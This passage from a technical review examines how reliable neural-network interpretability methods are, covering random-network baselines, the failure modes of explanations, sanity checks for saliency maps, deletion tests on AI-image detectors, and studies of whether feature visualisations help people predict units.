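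Two other studies from 2013 reached similar conclusions. Munoz (2013), writing for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, quotes the researcher Cayce Hook, who thought neuroscience may be especially persuasive, but not necessarily because of the images. Schweitzer, Baker and Risko (2013), in *Fooled By the Brain*, found a bias under some conditions but thought it might be limited to certain contexts. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* mentions a study in which some styles of brain image were more convincing than others. That study had no group without an image, so it can't show whether any image was more convincing than text alone.

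These results count against the claim that scientific images are inherently persuasive, at least for brain images and lay readers of news stories. They also weaken the analogy behind Leavitt and Morcos's warning about the "seductive allure" of visualisation. However, their warning is about researchers who feel they understand a network after looking at a picture of it, which an experiment on whether the public agrees with a news story does not test.

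Pictures can still affect belief in other settings. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* describes an effect called truthiness. People judged trivia statements, such as one about the relatives of macadamia nuts, to be true more often when they appeared with a photograph of the subject, even though the photograph contained no relevant evidence. Researchers have replicated this finding several times.

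A heatmap over a photograph might work similarly, because it includes a clear picture of the thing the caption names. An experimenter could test this by showing people the same claim about a classifier with no image, with a genuine heatmap, and with a heatmap from a randomised network. If both heatmaps increased belief in the claim equally, people would be responding to the presence of a picture rather than to what it shows about the classifier.

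### Dead salmons in neural networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the lesson of the salmon brain scan to neural networks. It defines a dead salmon as a case where researchers run a full analysis on a system known to lack the relevant mechanism and still get an explanation. Such cases exist for heatmaps, sparse autoencoders and several other methods.

The paper's main illustration, a chart of activations in a randomly weighted BERT, looks much like a thresholded brain image. Each cell in the grid represents one main direction of variation in one layer's activations, and is coloured only if activation along that direction correlates with whether a film review was favourable, at a significance threshold of 0.05. The grid deliberately omits any correction for multiple tests. This repeats the design that Taylor and colleagues blame for the misreading of the salmon, and a corrected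 grid beside the first would have been clearer. The paper also says that the salmon's brain regions appeared to predict social emotions, but Bennett and colleagues compared scans taken while photographs were shown with scans taken at rest, and did not test for emotions.

The paper's stronger evidence comes from a test with many random networks. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to *B* randomised ones, and count how many of the randomised networks score at least as well:

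p = (1 + number of random networks that match or beat the trained one) ÷ (*B* + 1)

With 100 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. With 20 it is 1/21, just under 0.05, so the test can take little compute.

The researchers used 100 random networks in each of three experiments with probes, simple models trained to read some property from a network's activations:

- For the sentiment of film reviews, a probe on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing. No layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks, though the later layers came closer.
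- For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers of BERT beat the random networks.
- For the location of places named in a text, the researchers used the language model Pythia-160m. The numbers that represent each word on entry to the network already accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. After passing through random layers, they still accounted for about 38%. The trained network did clearly better by its final layers.

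Places plotted from such predictions could therefore look somewhat like a world map even if the layers had learned nothing. But these random networks kept the trained word representations, so the comparison tests only what later layers add, and the model as a whole may still have learned geography. Similarly, a layer that is no better than a random one for predicting parts of speech may still contain that information, because much of it is available from the words themselves.

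### Four ways an explanation can fail

The paper distinguishes four failure modes:

- Estimation error means that the explanation varies with the random seed, the data or the settings, or that researchers did not correct for multiple tests.
- Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly.
- Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
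- A mismatch between measurement and claim means that researchers measured one thing and claimed another, for example by treating the fact that a probe can read a concept as proof that the network computes it.

The salmon result was an estimation error that a standard correction removed. The BERT illustration combines estimation error with a mismatch between what was measured and what was claimed, and comparisons with random networks can expose much of that mismatch. Non-identifiability is the deeper problem, according to the paper, because neither remedy solves it. If three explanations fit perfectly, more data and better error bars won't show which one is right.

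A small example makes this concrete. A network receives an input of 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A researcher proposes a circuit and tests it by setting everything outside it to 0. "A alone", "B alone" and "A and B" all reproduce the network's output perfectly. To tell them apart, the researcher can force one component to a value that does not match the input, for example by giving the network an input of 0 and forcing A or B to 1:

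| | Ordinary inputs | Input 0, A forced to 1 | Input 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real network | Output equals input | 1 | 1 |
| A alone | Output equals input | 1 | 0 (wrong) |
| B alone | Output equals input | 0 (wrong) | 1 |
| A and B | Output equals input | 1 | 1 |

A diagram of "A alone" would pass the usual test and still leave out half the mechanism. Large networks often have such backup routes, which the paper calls overdetermination. The problem mainly affects methods that intervene on a network. Methods that only observe it, such as probes, more often run into underspecification, where many different models fit the same data. More targeted interventions reduce overdetermination, while limiting the complexity of explanations reduces underspecification.

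### Reporting rules and rival views

The paper asks researchers to state the behaviour and inputs they are explaining, the questions the explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured error. They should report how much error remains, how much the result varies, and how it compares with random networks or other baselines. If several explanations fit, they should report all of them. They should also say whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternatives remain open. For a circuit diagram, these rules would require researchers to print "A alone" and "B alone" together, or add the experiment that rules them out.

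As the paper acknowledges, these rules do not prevent researchers from choosing questions that favour their preferred explanation; they only make the choice visible. The rule about several explanations is also hard to follow in practice. In the small example, the researchers knew which interventions would distinguish the candidate explanations, but finding such interventions in a large network is an open problem.

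One of the five rival views the paper answers is that better methods will solve these problems without a general statistical framework. The paper replies that many of the proposed improvements, such as random baselines, are already statistical remedies. That is fair, but it does not show that researchers need the whole framework to use them.

On a second view, a network really implements one particular algorithm. That may be true, according to the paper, but researchers would still need evidence that singles out that algorithm. Others would choose the simplest explanation that fits. In the example with A and B, "A alone" and "B alone" are equally simple, so simplicity is no reason to prefer either, and the complete answer is more complicated than both.

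The remaining two views are more modest. Some researchers treat explanations as descriptive statistics. The paper accepts this for describing a network, but not for claiming that a component performs a certain step. Others judge an explanation by whether it is useful. The paper argues that a test of usefulness also needs a baseline, since an explanation of a random network might score well too.

The paper's framework exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses. Many interpretability images begin as exploratory work. A researcher can use an untested picture to decide what to investigate next, but the exemption no longer applies if the researcher claims in the caption that the network uses a certain mechanism.

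## Saliency maps of image classifiers

Saliency maps are often captioned with the claim that a classifier based its answer on the highlighted pixels. Since 2018, researchers have tested such claims by randomising the classifier's weights, giving it unusual tasks and deleting the highlighted parts of the photograph.

### How a class score becomes a heatmap

The basic saliency map assigns each pixel *i* of a photograph *x* the derivative of the class score *S* with respect to that pixel, *E*ᵢ(*x*) = ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ. Suppose a photograph has only two pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and the classifier's score is *S* = 2*x*₁ − 3*x*₂. The photograph (0.9, 0.1) has a score of 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.5. Brightening pixel 1 by 0.01 raises the score by 0.02, and brightening pixel 2 by 0.01 lowers it by 0.03. Dividing each change by 0.01 gives the map (2, −3).

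Which pixel looks more important depends on the display. If the map shows absolute values, pixel 2 is brighter. Multiplying the map by the photograph instead gives 1.8 and −0.3, so pixel 1 dominates. Both displays are correct, but the derivative describes the effect of a small change in each pixel, and the product here is how much each pixel adds to the score compared with a black picture.

The colour scale of a saliency map can hide how strongly the classifier responds to the pixels. Researchers often divide a map by its largest value before colouring it, so maps with values (2, −3) and (0.02, −0.03) look the same.

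Smoothing makes a difference where the derivative changes abruptly. Many image classifiers contain ReLUs, functions that replace negative numbers with zero. If the score in the example passes through a ReLU, the photograph (0.6, 0.4) lies exactly at the switching point, because 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. With a slightly brighter pixel 1 the map is (2, −3), and with a slightly darker one it is (0, 0). SmoothGrad averages the maps of *N* noisy copies:

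*E*_smooth(*x*) = (1/*N*) Σ *E*(*x* + *g*ᵢ)

where each *g*ᵢ is fresh random noise. About half the copies fall on each side of the switching point, so the result is roughly (1, −1.5). This is steadier, but it describes many nearby photographs instead of the original one.

### Plausible maps and faithful maps

A saliency map is plausible if it highlights what a person would use to recognise the object, and faithful if it highlights what the classifier uses. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that might predict disease from a watermark on an X-ray. A faithful map would highlight the watermark, even though this would look wrong to a doctor. If the map highlighted the lungs instead, it would look right to the doctor but hide the classifier's reliance on the watermark.

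People can misread even a faithful map. Suppose pixel 1 records light from an object plus some glare, and pixel 2 records only the glare. A good classifier removes the glare by computing *S* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, so its map is (1, −1). The classifier needs pixel 2 even though that pixel has no connection with the object. Such an input is called a suppressor, and *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that many popular methods give importance to suppressors. Doing so correctly shows what the classifier uses, but it misleads readers who want to know which parts of the image are related to the object.

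A heatmap also shows which part of an input matters, but not which feature of that part. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify recordings of heartbeats, points out that a highlight on the T-wave, one of the bumps in each beat, could reflect its height, its shape or the interval that ends with it. The study also compared networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. All were accurate, but the correlation between their maps averaged only 0.52. Either the maps are partly noise, or equally good networks rely on different parts of the recording.

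### The 2018 sanity checks

A reader who compares a saliency map with the photograph can judge only whether the map is plausible. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al.) tested whether maps depend on what a network has learned by comparing maps made before and after randomising the network's weights.

Their largest test used Inception v3. They randomised its weights in 17 steps, from the output back to the input, until no learned weights remained. They also randomised single layers while keeping the rest intact, and repeated the tests on smaller networks that classified handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. They compared maps using two measures of visual similarity and rank correlation, which is 1 if the maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

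| Method | How it makes the map | After randomising the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Takes the derivative for each pixel | Map changed |
| Grad-CAM | Combines the coarse activation maps of a late layer, weighted by their derivatives | Map changed |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies the derivative by the photograph | Shape remained, signs changed |
| Integrated gradients | Averages derivatives along a path from a baseline, often black, to the photograph, then multiplies by the difference between the two | Shape remained, signs changed |
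| Guided backpropagation | Discards negative values at each ReLU while calculating the derivative | Map hardly changed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation | Map hardly changed |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM passed their randomisation tests, while guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed. For integrated gradients and gradient × input, the result depended on whether the maps showed the signs of their values. Viewers could still make out the bird from one photograph after several steps of randomisation, and the rank correlation without signs also showed that the maps still resembled the originals. With signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as randomisation began.

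Multiplying by the input image explains the difference, because black pixels always come out as zero. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, only the digit can light up in the map, even if the model's weights are random. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) also found that this multiplication carries the input's structure into the map, and that conclusions about images do not transfer directly to text.

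In another experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 0 might have the label 7. They trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of these labels, though the networks did no better than chance on new pictures. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer, and integrated gradients and gradient × input still showed the digit's shape. An analyst could easily have mistaken the maps from these last three methods for explanations of a working classifier.

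### Why an edge map looks right

Convolutional networks, a common kind of image classifier, apply the same small filter at every position, and this alone can make edges visible in a saliency map. For example, a row of six pixels might have the values 1, 1, 1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. An arbitrarily chosen filter doubles the right-hand pixel in each neighbouring pair and subtracts the left-hand one. A ReLU then sets negative results to zero, and the score is the sum of the results.

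The filter's results are all positive in the flat parts of the row. Each pixel there adds 2 to the score as a right-hand pixel and subtracts 1 as a left-hand one, so its derivative is 1. At the drop from 1 to 0.2, the filter's result is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, which the ReLU turns into zero. The pixel just before the drop therefore loses its −1 effect and has a derivative of 2, while the pixel just after it loses its +2 effect and has a derivative of −1. Apart from the ends of the row, the map is 1, 2, −1, 1, so the edge stands out even though the filter has learned nothing.

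Other filters respond to other edges, so a layer with many random filters can pick out much of an object's outline. Adebayo and colleagues derived the same effect for a network with one layer of 3 × 3 filters and suggested that deeper networks may behave similarly. They also showed that an edge detector, which uses no network, produces images very similar to some saliency maps.

Photographs in standard datasets often show one centred object, and its outline includes the parts a person would point to, such as a beak or a wing. An edge map therefore looks like an explanation of the classifier's output, whatever the network has learned.

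### Objections to the sanity checks

A saliency map can stay the same after the network is randomised and still be correct. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) pointed out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that if a picture contains only a digit, a random network may respond to the digit, as a trained one does. An accurate map would then highlight the digit for both networks. They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should use features that a random one would not single out.

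In one task, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and a network learned to name only the object from one of two groups. The guided backpropagation maps of the trained network highlighted the espresso, while those of a random network highlighted both objects. In another task, each image showed a digit with a shape added. One network learned to identify the shape and another the digit, and each network's maps highlighted the object it had to identify.

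These experiments show that guided backpropagation can depend on learned weights, although Yona and Greenfeld relied on looking at example maps. The experiments do not make the method's maps of ordinary photographs more informative. If a trained network and a random one give nearly the same map of a bird, that map is weak evidence about what the trained network learned, even if the method works better elsewhere.

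The result also depends on how researchers measure similarity. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined the structural similarity index, one of the visual measures in the 2018 tests. For maps *A* and *B*, part of its formula is

(2σ_AB + *C*) ÷ (σ_A² + σ_B² + *C*)

where σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much each map varies, σ_AB measures how much they vary together, and *C* is a constant. If both variances are 1 and *C* is 0.01, two identical maps score 1. Two unrelated maps of random noise score 0.01 ÷ 2.01, or about 0.005. A method that produced fresh noise every time would therefore pass almost perfectly while explaining nothing. Gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, which may account for part of their good result.

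Binder and colleagues also argued that a faithful map should stay partly the same when only the later layers are randomised. If the early layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the later layers cannot respond to it either, so the lake should be dark in the maps from both before and after randomisation. This argument justifies some similarity after the first steps of randomisation, but it is a weaker defence of guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly changed even when every layer was random.

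In another experiment, which covered parts of photographs with blurred patches, guided backpropagation predicted the effect on the classifier's output better than the gradient did, even though only the gradient passes the randomisation test. This may be because a classifier's evidence usually lies on the object, so a map of outlines could do well in this experiment even if it ignored the weights. Comparing guided backpropagation with an ordinary edge detector would help to test this explanation.

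Researchers still use the randomisation check, but it is better supported as a minimum requirement than as a way to rank methods. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) describes sensitivity to the weights as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two revised versions of the check, one that averages over several samples to reduce noise and one that avoids biased similarity scores. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists the check as a test of fidelity to the model.

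Some researchers infer too much when a saliency method passes a randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity between maps before and after randomisation and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", but maps of random noise would also have low similarity.

### Bilodeau's impossibility result

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a popular family of methods cannot reliably answer a simple question: if this pixel became brighter, would the score rise or fall? The family includes integrated gradients and SHAP, which shares out the score among the inputs. Its members have two properties that researchers often cite as reasons to trust them:

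- Completeness means that the values in the map add up to the difference between the photograph's score and the score of a baseline, such as a black image.
- Linearity means that if a classifier simply adds up separate contributions from its inputs, each input's value depends only on its own contribution.

For a classifier with one input variable, completeness alone fixes the value in the map, which must equal the change in score from the baseline to the input. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. Classifier A's score rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Classifier B's score also starts at 0, but it rises to 1.5 halfway, falls to 1 at the input, and keeps falling beyond it. Both maps show the value 1, but a slightly larger input would raise A's score and lower B's.

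The theorem extends this to many inputs. For any two kinds of behaviour near a photograph, such as the output rising or falling, a flexible enough class of networks contains two networks, one with each behaviour, that have the same value in the map. In the worst case, therefore, no rule for interpreting that value alone can distinguish the two behaviours better than guessing.

Bilodeau and colleagues' worst-case result does not apply to the plain gradient for sufficiently small changes, because the derivative describes exactly what such changes do. Larger changes can still have a different effect. A worst case also need not be typical, but they proved that the value has the wrong sign for more than a quarter of the curves in a very simple family.

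They then trained ten networks on each of several real datasets and varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range. For images, integrated gradients, SHAP, SmoothGrad, the plain gradient and another method, LIME, all did about as well as guessing. This experiment is weak evidence about larger highlighted regions, because the researchers varied single pixels, which seldom matter much to an image classifier. As an alternative, they propose defining the question precisely, changing the input many times and recording what the model does.

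People can also alter a saliency map without changing the classifier's prediction, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes in arguing that explanations should be treated as statistical estimates.

### Deleting what a map highlights

*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, July 2026) tested saliency maps by deleting the image regions they highlight. The study concerns online marketplaces, where a customer can use an AI-made photograph to claim a refund. A detector estimates the probability that a photograph is AI-made, and the researchers asked whether a saliency map could support the detector's verdict if the customer appeals.

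They set a rule for accepting a map before reporting any results. Deleting what the map highlights must change the detector's score more than deleting what a trivial control highlights, and the 95% interval for the difference must lie above zero. They used three controls that ignore the detector: random noise, the edges in the photograph and a blob in the centre.

For each map, the researchers blurred regions of the photograph in order of importance and averaged the drop in the score. They compared this with the drop for the random map, on a scale normalised with the original photograph and a fully blurred copy. They tested fifteen methods, nine from earlier research and six of their own, on 200 photographs with an AI-edited area and 60 fully generated images. The table gives the results for ten methods and two controls, with 95% intervals in brackets:

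| Map | Advantage over random, edited photographs | Advantage over random, generated images |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | +0.177 (0.148 to 0.208) | +0.106 (0.071 to 0.148) |
| Occlusion | +0.176 (0.139 to 0.220) | +0.113 (0.062 to 0.155) |
| Attention rollout | +0.159 (0.126 to 0.197) | +0.078 (0.056 to 0.100) |
| Region ensemble | +0.155 (0.124 to 0.193) | +0.059 (0.026 to 0.089) |
| SmoothGrad | +0.128 (0.093 to 0.176) | +0.069 (0.045 to 0.096) |
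| Integrated gradients | +0.119 (0.088 to 0.158) | +0.069 (0.048 to 0.092) |
| Raw attention | +0.065 (0.032 to 0.103) | −0.032 (−0.073 to 0.004) |
| LayerCAM | +0.025 (−0.007 to 0.074) | +0.015 (−0.005 to 0.036) |
| Grad-CAM | +0.006 (−0.034 to 0.053) | −0.042 (−0.077 to −0.011) |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.002 (−0.027 to 0.036) | −0.016 (−0.038 to 0.007) |
| Centre control | +0.037 (−0.055 to 0.098) | −0.058 (−0.120 to −0.002) |
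| Edge control | +0.015 (−0.009 to 0.040) | −0.037 (−0.085 to 0.005) |

Twelve of the fifteen methods passed on edited photographs and eight on generated images. The five methods missing from the table all passed on edited photographs, with advantages of 0.045 to 0.135, and two of them also passed on generated images. Chance cannot explain this many passes, since fifteen useless methods would average only about 0.4 passes per set of images (15 × 0.025). No version of Grad-CAM passed on either set, although Grad-CAM had passed the 2018 sanity checks on a different kind of network.

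The published margins are all measured against a random map, which makes the weaker passes less convincing. On edited photographs, four methods passed with advantages of only 0.045 to 0.065. The interval for the centre control, a blob in the middle of the picture, extends to 0.098, so these methods may be no better than that control.

The test also favours methods that resemble it. RISE repeatedly hides random parts of a photograph, and occlusion hides one patch at a time, so both directly measure the effect of removing parts of the image. Occlusion also uses blur, as the test does. When the researchers filled deleted regions with an average colour instead of blurring them, on an earlier version of the detector, the advantage of their region-based methods changed sign. They did not repeat this check on the final detector.

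No method beat the random map on that earlier detector. The detector had classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and its score was almost constant, so a map had little to explain. Both tests used the same methods, so whether a map passes depends on the detector as well as the method.

Kuturin and colleagues also measured how well each map matched the area that an editing tool had been asked to change. On a scale where a perfect match is 1, the centre control, a blob that ignores the detector, scored 0.462. The best method, the region ensemble, scored 0.466. Occlusion scored only 0.256, although it was among the best in the deletion test. A moderator who judged maps by whether they covered the edit would therefore rate the blob above occlusion. One of the researchers' own methods passed the deletion test on both sets of images but matched the edited area less well than random noise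 did.

### How people read saliency maps

Experiments suggest that people accept some kinds of inaccurate saliency map more readily than others. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, people judged whether Grad-CAM maps lined up with objects in photographs. They were more likely to accept a map that covered too much than one that covered too little, and they responded more favourably to maps whose values were nearly all high or low. Their judgements also depended on whether the map was shown as a cut-out mask, contour lines or a heatmap, which suggests that they used the extra detail in contours and heatmaps.

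The participants judged only whether a map fitted the object, not whether the classifier had used that object. In the study's example of how these can differ, a map covers a beagle well, and a viewer may conclude that the classifier's answer is "beagle" when it is "grass".

In *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*, Schneider (2026) tested seven heatmap methods on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, using nearly 2,000 artworks and a survey of people with training in art history. Schneider concluded that the maps capture some aspects of human interpretation, depending on how stable a concept is and how well the model represents it.

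To measure the maps' accuracy, Schneider drew a box around the main highlighted area and compared it with a box that marked the correct object. The first box depends on the brightness threshold used to draw it, so Schneider used the most favourable threshold for each method. A box counted as correct if the overlap was at least 30% of the total area the two boxes covered. In one collection, the best method found 66% of large objects but only 9% of small ones. A poor match could mean that the map is unfaithful or that CLIP does not recognise the saint or symbol. Even an art historian who knows exactly where the symbol is cannot tell from the map which explanation is right.

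## Feature visualisations of single units

A feature visualisation is an image computed to make a unit respond as strongly as possible. Researchers use it to try to show what the unit responds to in general, whereas a saliency map describes a classifier's response to one photograph. Feature visualisations can be striking, but in experiments they have helped people predict a unit's behaviour no better than ordinary photographs did. They are more convincing when combined with other tests, as in a 2020 study of units that detect curves.

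### Activation maximisation

The usual method is activation maximisation, which Erhan and colleagues introduced in 2009. If *a*(*x*) is the unit's activation for an image *x*, the goal is the image with the highest activation:

*x*\* = arg max *a*(*x*)

No program can try every possible image. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) describes a search by small steps instead:

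1. Start with an image, usually random noise.
2. Calculate the derivative of the activation with respect to each pixel.
3. Change each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation: *x* ← *x* + *η* ∂*a*/∂*x*, where *η* sets the size of the step.
4. Repeat for a set number of steps.

The program changes the image using the same kind of derivative that a basic saliency map displays. The search finds only a local maximum, so a different starting image can lead to a different picture.

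The main argument for synthetic images is that some things nearly always occur together in photographs. Dogs' eyes usually appear on dogs' faces, for example, so photographs alone may not reveal which of the two a unit responds to. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) argues that a visualisation establishes a causal link because everything in it "was added to cause the neuron to fire more". That would be true if the program generating the image only raised the activation, but such a program rarely produces a recognisable picture.

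### How constraints shape the picture

Without constraints, the search ends in noise and fine repeated patterns that the unit responds to strongly but that do not occur in real life. *Feature Visualization* compares them to optical illusions. To get a more natural picture, researchers can subtract a penalty:

*x*\* = arg max [*a*(*x*) − *λR*(*x*)]

*R*(*x*) is high for images that look unnatural, and *λ* sets its weight. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) uses total variation as *R*(*x*), which is high when neighbouring pixels differ a lot.

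A penalty can hide what a unit detects. Suppose an image has two pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and a unit detects edges by computing *a* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. With no penalty, the best image is white beside black, with an activation of 1. If the penalty is *λ*(*x*₁ − *x*₂)², the best difference between the pixels is 1/(2*λ*) for any *λ* of at least 0.5. At *λ* = 5 the difference is only 0.1, so the best image for this edge detector is two nearly identical greys.

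Other constraints change the search itself. For most images in *Feature Visualization*, the program took 2,560 steps. At each step it shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. Only patterns that survived these changes could build up. The program also adjusted waves of different frequencies instead of single pixels, which made the pictures look better and develop faster. The article leaves open whether this only speeds up the search or also favours certain pictures.

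Researchers have often chosen constraints for how they make the images look. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several new ones because earlier versions of the method had "produced less recognizable images". The most realistic images come from using a learned prior, a second model trained on real images that steers the search towards similar ones. Viewers cannot tell which details of the result come from the unit and which from the second model, much as a template can supply the shape seen in an averaged protein image.

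Even with constraints, a network may misclassify a picture generated to represent one of its classes. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, generated pictures for the classes of several networks and had each network classify them. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, assigned only 21% of the pictures made with a standard method to the intended class, even though the method works by raising the score for that class. The researchers think irrelevant details in the pictures caused the errors.

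Their own method, VITAL, adjusts an image until the activations in several layers are distributed much as they are for a set of real photographs, rather than maximising an activation. The set contains photographs of the class being visualised or, for a unit inside the network, the cropped photographs that activate it most. ResNet-50 classified 99.9% of the resulting class pictures correctly. CLIP, which was not used to make them, classified 67% correctly, compared with 7% for the standard method and 69% for real photographs. In a study, 58 participants also rated VITAL's pictures more highly and described them more accurately.

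These scores show that the pictures are recognisable, but they are weaker evidence about what the network has learned. A picture made to match photographs of zebras is likely to look like a zebra partly because of the photographs chosen. Running VITAL on a randomised network would help show how much the photographs contribute.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, try to make the compromise between natural and strongly activating images explicit. They replace the search for one best image with a rule for drawing many:

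*q*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) exp(*βs*(*x*))

Here *p*(*x*) is how common an image is among natural images, *s*(*x*) is the feature's activation, and *β* sets how strongly to favour high activations. If 1% of natural images have an activation of 5 and the rest have 0, that 1% makes up about 11% of the images drawn at *β* = 0.5 and 60% at *β* = 1. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for a given average activation, images drawn this way differ from natural images as little as possible by a standard measure. They tested the method on features from DINOv3, a recent vision model. But they have to approximate *p*(*x*) with an image generator, so the images can still contain details that come from the generator.

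### Can people predict what a unit will do?

If a picture shows what makes a unit respond, a person who has seen it should be able to predict how the unit's response changes when part of a photograph is missing. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this with units from nine layers of InceptionV1, the classifier used for the Activation Atlas.

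Participants saw nine reference images for a unit and two copies of a photograph that activated it strongly. A plain square of 90 × 90 pixels hid a different part of each copy. The researchers had tried every position for the square and chosen the two that left the activation highest and lowest. Participants picked the copy that they thought still activated the unit more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They needed no knowledge of neural networks, because the instructions described the task as picking the image a machine would favour.

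Each of five groups had 50 crowd workers and a different kind of reference image:

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Feature visualisations | 67 to 68% |
| Photographs that activate the unit most, a mixture of these and visualisations, or photographs blurred except for one important patch | 66 to 67% |

Only the group without reference images differed significantly from the others. Participants in that group made about 1.5 correct choices per error, compared with about two for those who saw visualisations. Some of that success required no knowledge of the unit. Always choosing the copy in which the square hid less of the main object was right 63% of the time, and so was always choosing the copy in which it hid an area with less contrast.

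The two lead researchers answered every trial themselves to check whether the crowd workers had been careless. They scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the workers, despite being experts on the task and knowing how the images had been made. Inattention or confusion therefore cannot explain much of the poor performance. Two people are too few to rule out that long practice with visualisations would help, as it can with brain recordings.

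The experiment has other limits. A square of fixed size may not cover exactly the part that matters, and some units were much easier than others. The reference photographs came from the same collection as the test photographs, which may have made them easier to use. That would matter less if the aim were to predict how a unit responds to photographs. An earlier experiment by the same group asked people which of two different photographs activated a unit more, and reference photographs helped them more than visualisations did.

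*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the task with two different photographs to compare nine networks. The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million weights, and their training collections ranged from one million to 400 million images. The study collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units, and about 76,000 of those responses passed its quality checks.

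Larger networks and larger training datasets did not make single units easier to interpret. None of the newer networks did better than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), and two of the most recent designs did worse. People answered correctly about 80% of the time when they had photographs as references. Visualisations were less helpful than photographs in every network for which the researchers had both.

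Even the 80% depended on an easy test, in which one photograph was among those in the collection that activated the unit most strongly and the other was among those that activated it least. With slightly less extreme photographs, accuracy dropped sharply, and with visualisations it fell close to chance. People had learned something about a unit's strongest responses but little about the rest of its behaviour.

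The method could explain part of the difference between networks. Researchers had refined feature visualisation mostly on GoogLeNet, and the 2023 study retuned only the method's most important settings for the other networks. Single units may also be the wrong thing to interpret if a network stores its features as directions across many units. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) therefore studies features from sparse autoencoders in six vision models. Participants either click where they expect a feature to appear in a new image or describe the feature in their own words. They see a visualisation, the photographs that activate the feature most and heatmaps together, so the experiment measures how well people understand the feature but not how much the visualisation contributes.

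### Different paths through the network

A feature visualisation may activate a unit for different reasons than a photograph does. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this by comparing the activations that each produces in earlier layers. They used the class units in InceptionV1's final layer because the training labels specify what each of these should detect. If a visualisation for "cat" shows the features the network uses to recognise real cats, it should activate many of the same earlier units as photographs of cats.

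For each layer, they ranked the units by their activation to each image and measured how similar the rankings were for two images. They set the scale so that photographs of the same class scored 1 on average and photographs of different classes scored 0. In about the first two-thirds of the layers, visualisations scored close to 0 when compared with photographs of their own class. In those layers, a visualisation for a cat class was therefore about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity rose only in the last third.

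Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images. The result is good evidence for class units, but the conclusion is broader than the test. They accept that processing may differ in the earliest layers, but expect it to be similar in the middle layers, where units respond to parts of objects. However, photographs of one class share backgrounds as well as objects, and a visualisation could omit the backgrounds and still show something the unit detects. The test also doesn't cover units in early layers, where processing has had fewer layers in which to diverge.

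The same paper proves that even a perfect visualisation can say little about other inputs. Consider two units that each look at a two-pixel image:

- Unit A computes 0.9*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂.
- Unit B computes 0.1*x*₁ + 0.9*x*₂.

Units A and B both have their highest activation, 1, for an all-white image and their lowest, 0, for an all-black one, so their visualisations are identical. Yet for an image with a white left pixel and a black right one, A's activation is 0.9 and B's is 0.1. If the images had only one pixel, the two extremes would determine a straight line and therefore every activation in between.

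Geirhos and colleagues prove that for any unit in a neural network, there is another possible unit that reaches the same highest and lowest activations on the same images but behaves very differently on other images. No method that uses only these extremes can guarantee a better prediction of the unit's activation on other images than always guessing halfway between the highest and lowest. Better guarantees become possible with strong extra knowledge about the unit, such as a low limit on how quickly its activation can change as the image changes.

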